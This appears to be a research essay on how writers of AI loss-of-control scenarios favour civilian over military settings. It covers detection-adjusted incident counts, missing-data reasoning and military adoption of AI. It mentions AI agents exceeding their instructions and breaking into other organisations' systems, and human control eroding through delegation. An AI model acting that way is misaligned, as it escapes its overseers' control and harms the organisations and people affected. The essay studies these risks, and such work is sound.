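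This explanation fits *Gradual Disempowerment* less well. Kulveit and colleagues list affiliations with universities, research institutes and a government research agency, but no AI company. So the fullest account of civilian delegation in the set comes from people who, judging by those affiliations, worked outside the industry. Critch once worked as an algorithmic stock trader, which may have made it natural for him to imagine companies dealing with one another at machine speed. But he also wrote the war story, so his background can't have prevented him from thinking about armies.

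Writers may say less about military AI because they are wary of publishing dangerous details. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says in a note that its bioterrorism story is deliberately vague to avoid inspiring an attack. Its story about automated warfare has no such note, and nothing in it would help anyone build a weapon. Caution may therefore make military stories vaguer, and it surely silences writers with security clearances, but it's a weak explanation for leaving armies out altogether.

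The explanation that fits Critch best is that the mechanism can work in any setting. If rivalry pushes people to hand over control wherever speed brings an advantage, companies and armies are both examples of the same process. He calls wars and economies the relatively "obvious" examples and suspects that there are many more. A writer who holds this view can pick whichever example readers will find easiest to follow, so the choice of a company is weak evidence of where the writer expects the process to do the most harm.

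A shared mechanism can still be stronger in companies than in armies, or the reverse. Companies compete every day and can go bankrupt within a year. Most armies spend long periods without fighting, so an inefficient one may survive for decades. On the other hand, a company that loses a customer can try again, while a general who responds too slowly may lose a war. A writer can't tell from incentives alone which pressure removes human control faster and has to rely on evidence about real institutions, so the difference between civilian and military records matters.

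### Measuring the bias directly

None of the six texts or the two surveys of researchers measures whether access to civilian data changes how people rate civilian and military scenarios. The paper on military cyber agents is the closest in subject because it argues that AI safety researchers have underestimated a military danger, but it doesn't test why they might have done so.

An experiment could test whether detail alone changes people's estimates of these risks. Researchers might ask 200 people who work on AI risk to estimate the chance of losing control through civilian delegation and through military use. They would then randomly give half the group a detailed summary of civilian usage logs and the other half an equally detailed summary of military deployments, and ask again. Both summaries would have to contain facts that the participants already accepted, so that only the amount of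 detail differed. If each half raised its estimate for the setting it had read about, the added detail would be the cause.

The result would apply to people who read summaries for an hour, not to authors who spend months on a scenario and receive criticism from colleagues. Researchers could study those authors by interviewing them about drafts they abandoned. If a writer dropped a military chapter because she couldn't find enough sources, that would be direct evidence of the streetlight effect, but her published text wouldn't show it.

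## Comparing two settings when one is harder to see

Suppose a researcher has collected every public report of an AI system exceeding its instructions, and far more of them come from companies than from armed forces. Before she can compare the two, she has to allow for the cases that never became public. The simplest correction is:

estimated real cases = reported cases × precision ÷ detection probability

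Precision is the share of reported cases that are real and correctly described, so multiplying the number of reported cases by it removes the false reports. Dividing the result by the detection probability, the chance that a real case becomes public, accounts for the real cases that did not. If one real case in four becomes public, each true report represents four real cases.

### A worked example

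In this invented example, the public learns of 90 civilian cases and 5 military ones, all true. The chance that a case becomes public is 90% for civilian cases and 5% for military ones. Dividing the reported cases by these chances gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 civilian cases and 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 military cases. The two settings have had the same number of cases, although about 95% of the reported ones are civilian.

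The military estimate changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Military reports | Precision | Detection probability | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 500 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 60 |

The same five reports are compatible with military cases being a fifth as common as civilian ones or five times as common. In this example, false reports affect the estimate less than the detection probability does. If two of the five reports are false, the estimate falls by 40%, whereas lowering the detection probability from 0.25 to 0.01 multiplies it by 25.

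Chance also matters when there are so few reports. Even if the researcher knew that the military detection probability was exactly 0.05, five reports would be unsurprising with anywhere from about 30 to 230 real cases. Her civilian estimate would probably be within about seven cases of the true number.

### Where a detection probability could come from

A civilian detection probability of 0.9 is generous. AI agents had been breaking into other organisations' systems for months before any developer disclosed it in July 2026. If the true probability were 0.3, the 90 civilian reports would imply 300 cases.

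Researchers can sometimes measure what share of events a source detects by checking it against a better source. According to Democracy Now! (2017), the US-led coalition fighting Islamic State acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated a sample of the strikes in person and found that one in five had killed civilians. If their sample was typical, the coalition had acknowledged about one in 31 of the strikes that killed civilians, a detection probability of roughly 0.03.

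The gap had causes besides secrecy. The Week's *America-led airstrikes are killing a staggering number of Iraqi civilians* reports that the coalition relied mostly on video and its own strike records and rarely considered outside reports, so it may not have known about many of the deaths. An army could miss AI failures in the same way. If it notices half of them and a tenth of those become public, the detection probability is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Opening the army's files would reveal only the half it had noticed.

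The figure of 0.03 doesn't apply to AI incidents, though. Journalists can find the rubble of a bombed house and the relatives of the dead, but an AI agent that exceeded its orders may leave only a log file. The figure also measures only what the coalition admitted, and the public can learn of a case in other ways.

Uneven detection can also create a false pattern. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) compared media reports of violence with military records to check a claim that cellphones increase violence. Part of the apparent effect came from the reporting, because attacks are more likely to be reported where people have phones. Similarly, an army that monitors its AI agents closely might seem to have more trouble with them than an army that doesn't monitor them.

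When neither source is complete, the overlap between them can help estimate the total number of incidents. Suppose auditors find 20 military incidents and journalists, working separately, find 10, of which 2 are also on the auditors' list. The journalists found 2 of the auditors' 20, so they detect about 10% of incidents, and their 10 incidents suggest a total of about 100.

This method requires the two searches to be independent, which is unlikely in wartime. *Strategic Reporting*, by Gibilisco and Steinberg, presents a mathematical model of how governments and non-governmental organisations report illegitimate violence, such as the killing of non-combatants. In the model, both under-report more in the same circumstances. If the same holds for AI, cases missing from one list will tend to be missing from the other. The lists will then overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimated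 total will be too low.

### What silence is worth

The formula is useless when there are no reports, because zero divided by any detection probability is still zero. The researcher can instead ask how likely it would be to see no reports if incidents were happening.

Suppose she is weighing two hypotheses about an army. The first is that its expected number of incidents over the past year was three, and the second is that it had none. If incidents occur and become public independently of one another, the expected number of public reports under the first hypothesis is three times the detection probability, *d*. The chance of no reports is then e^(−3d), where e is about 2.718.

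If three incidents are expected, the chance of silence is about 0.07 with civilian-style detection of 0.9 and about 0.86 with detection of 0.05. If there were no incidents, silence would be certain, leaving aside false reports. If the researcher starts at even odds between these hypotheses, her new probability for "three expected" is the chance of silence under that hypothesis divided by the sum of the chances under both. That is 0.07 ÷ 1.07, or about 6%, with good detection and 0.86 ÷ 1.86, or about 46%, with poor detection.

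A lack of reported problems should reassure an analyst a lot about a well-observed industry but only slightly about an army, which is harder to observe. The lack of reports still counts in the army's favour, so treating it as proof of a cover-up is a mistake.

Hearing of no incidents is stronger evidence against a large number of them than against a small number. If the alternative were 30 expected incidents instead of three, she would have only a 22% chance of hearing of none, even with poor detection, and her probability for that alternative would fall from 50% to about 18%.

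But that calculation depends on each incident having a separate chance of becoming public. If one security rule covers all 30, there might be a 5% chance that all become public and a 95% chance that none do. Hearing of none would then lower her probability only to about 49%. Cases can come to light in clusters, as they did among AI developers in 2026.

### When the gravest cases are the most secret

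The formula also assumes that every military case has the same chance of becoming public. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out when analysts can safely ignore why data are missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* (van Buuren) uses the example of a weighing scale to explain the resulting categories.

If a scale's battery runs out, the lost readings don't depend on what was being weighed. These data are "missing completely at random", and the remaining readings are fewer but still representative. If the scale fails more often on a soft surface, and someone has recorded the surface each time, the data are "missing at random", and an analyst can correct for the failures by analyzing each surface separately. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the data are "missing not at random". The remaining readings are then too light on average, and an analyst can't detect this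 from the readings alone.

Giving civilian and military cases different detection probabilities is like treating the two surfaces separately. It works if, within the military, a grave case is as likely to become public as a minor one. Suppose the 100 military cases in the worked example consist of 80 minor ones, each with a 6% chance of becoming public, and 20 grave ones, each with a 1% chance. On average the public would hear of 4.8 minor cases and 0.2 grave ones, or five in all, so the overall detection probability is still 0.05 and the formula still gives 100.

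The researcher would have the right total but the wrong idea of how serious the cases were. Grave cases are a fifth of the real ones but only one in 25 of the reports, so about four times out of five, none of her five reports would describe a grave case. She could easily conclude that military AI goes wrong only in minor ways.

In Gibilisco and Steinberg's model, a government has more reason to conceal its violence when disclosure would lose it a lot of public support, and real governments may well behave this way. But severity can also make a case easier to detect. Our World in Data's *Why do some terrorist attacks receive more media attention than others* reports that the deadliest attacks get the most coverage. Shaver's *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest* compared news-based datasets with official records from five countries, including Iraq and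 Syria, and found that under-reporting depended on the intensity of the violence, the weapon, the target and the perpetrator.

A single detection probability for all military cases is probably wrong for most of them. If an AI system directed a missile into a crowded market, the explosion would be news within the hour, though the AI's role might stay hidden for years. If a system inside a nuclear command post raised a false alarm and an officer dismissed it, the public might never hear about it.

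### A range instead of one corrected figure

For data missing not at random, van Buuren recommends learning more about why they are missing or testing how much the result changes under different assumptions. The economist Charles Manski developed a stricter version of the second approach, in which the analyst first works out what can be concluded without assuming anything about the missing data.

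Suppose an auditor asks 100 military units whether an AI system has ever exceeded its instructions. Forty reply, and four of those say yes. If the replies are accurate, the true share is between 4% (if none of the other 60 units had an incident) and 64% (if all of them did).

If the auditor ignores the units that didn't reply, the estimate is 10%, but this assumes that those units were just like the ones that replied. The auditor could instead assume only that units with something to hide were less likely to reply, which gives a range of 10% to 64%. Anyone who rejects that assumption can go back to the wider range.

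A count of incidents has no fixed maximum like the 100 units. In the worked example, five true reports prove only that there were at least five cases, and any upper limit depends on an assumption about detection. If the researcher thinks that military detection is between 0.01 and 0.25 and that between 60% and 100% of the reports are true, her estimate ranges from 12 to 500 military cases. The civilian estimate of 100 falls inside that range, so she can't say which setting has had more cases, though readers would have thought she could if she had published only a corrected figure of 60.

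She can also work out the detection probability below which military cases would outnumber civilian ones. It is 0.05 if all five reports are true and 0.03 if three are. Readers can then argue about whether so few military cases become public, which is easier than arguing about an unexplained total.

### Objections to correcting the counts

Nobody knows the detection probability, so a corrected count can reflect what the analyst already believed. Someone who fears military AI can choose 0.01 and estimate 500 cases, while a sceptic can choose 0.25 and estimate 20, and both can say they calculated the figure from public reports. The National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) warns that conclusions from incomplete data rest on "subjective, untestable assumptions", and that users of common methods don't always know which assumptions they are making.

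This is a good reason to distrust a single corrected figure, but using the raw counts doesn't avoid the problem. Anyone who compares 90 civilian reports with 5 military ones and concludes that civilian failures are 18 times as common has assumed that failures are equally likely to be detected in both settings, which is hard to believe. A better precaution is to choose a range of detection probabilities for both settings before looking at the counts.

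A second objection, which is correct, is that secrecy is not evidence of danger. Armies keep plenty of dull things secret, and poor detection only means that a lack of reported incidents changes the researcher's belief less. If she had started with a 5% probability that the army had incidents at a rate of three a year, seeing no reports with a detection probability of 0.05 would lower it to about 4%. She would need some other reason to be alarmed.

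Counts also don't measure severity, even after correcting for detection. Multiplying the number of cases by their average harm doesn't solve this, because the average could depend almost entirely on one disaster that hasn't happened yet.

### Whether armies have weaker brakes

Because there is so little to learn from counts, a writer has to consider how different institutions adopt AI and correct its mistakes. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, argues that the forces that slow adoption elsewhere are weaker in the military. The paper responds to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology" and expect it to spread gradually, as electricity did, because institutions are cautious and changing how people work is expensive. They make an exception for military AI, which they say needs its own analysis.

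Sullivan starts by arguing that a profitable company can wait for others to try a new tool, but an army fears that its rivals won't wait. The Pentagon's AI strategy directs the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Under the strategy, exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI could lose resources.

He adds that armies don't suffer most of the consequences of their mistakes. A hospital that relies on a bad diagnostic tool can expect a lawsuit, but when a weapons project fails, taxpayers cover the loss, and when a targeting system fails, civilians may die. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding the errors. A judge will notice if a chatbot invents a legal precedent, but nobody outside the Israeli army can check how accurate Lavender was.

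One of his legal points is directly relevant to loss of control. The law of war requires commanders to weigh civilian harm against military advantage for each strike, not for the whole campaign. Software that finds many more lawful targets could therefore greatly increase the number of civilians killed without any strike breaking the law. Officers might approve every strike without ever deciding whether the total number of civilian deaths was acceptable.

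*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) is the best test of the claim about speed. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight kinds of barrier, including technical problems, military culture, factory capacity and human oversight. The Pentagon's Replicator programme set out in 2023 to deliver several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025, but had delivered only hundreds of drones by then. Two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucracy for much of the shortfall.

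The barriers also remain in combat. Steckler reports that in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis in Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because he wasn't sure about using it in battle. His decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that danger always pushes commanders towards AI. Sullivan also underrates how much of the harm from equipment failures falls on armies themselves, since their soldiers can die.

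Targeting software fits Sullivan's account better, because installing it doesn't require building a factory. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The official said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. But the military struck only about 340 targets a day in the first weeks of the Iran war. If the 5,000 figure is right, either most of the processed targets weren't worth striking, or something other than the software limited the strikes, such as aircraft, bombs or human approval.

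Governments can also remove restraints. In May 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* reports that India deployed an AI-assisted air-defence system called Akashteer in 2024 before fully settling the procedures for its use. Steckler expects a total war with an equal adversary to weaken most of the eight barriers. Scenario writers therefore shouldn't assume that peacetime caution would survive such a war.

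Part of Sullivan's evidence has the same weakness as the incident counts. Lavender and the war in Iran are famous, but systems that officers tried and abandoned rarely make the news, so a list of well-known cases will make military adoption look faster than it is. The Pentagon's strategy is evidence of what its leaders want, which they don't always get, as Replicator showed. Comparing the military with health care also favours Sullivan's case, because health care is unusually cautious. AI companies hand work to agents much faster than hospitals do.

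His claim that military mistakes are harder to correct is stronger than his claim that armies adopt AI faster. For example, the coalition judged its own strikes using records that missed most of the civilian deaths implied by Khan and Gopal's sample. Hiding a failure from the public does no harm to control if the army has noticed and fixed it, but secrecy can let a failure continue if it also keeps away the people who would have noticed. On this evidence, it is more plausible that an army adopts AI slowly but goes for years without discovering what is wrong with it than that every army automates overnight.

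### Practical rules for a scenario writer

1. Define a case before counting, and use the same definition in both settings. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), official sources list 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons, but many near misses don't meet the official definition. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a study that found at least 1,200 weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Dividing 32 by 1,200 wouldn't give a detection probability, because one figure counts accidents and the other counts weapons.

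2. Note how each case came to light, and whether anyone has searched the other setting as thoroughly.

3. Publish the range and the assumption that would reverse the ranking. "Military cases are more common if fewer than one in twenty becomes public" tells a reader more than "military cases may be under-reported".

4. Move the story to the other setting and see what breaks. Take a retailer that can no longer order stock without its AI system and turn it into an army's supply command. If the plot still works, the retailer was only a convenient example. If it fails because the army keeps reserve staff who practise working without computers, the writer has found a real difference between the two settings.

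5. Mark which steps have a documented precedent and which are guesses. Do this for civilian stories too, where a familiar setting can make an invented step feel like something that has already happened.

6. Estimate likelihood and harm separately. A writer who thinks that a military failure is less likely but far more destructive should say both, so that a reader who disagrees about one can keep the other.
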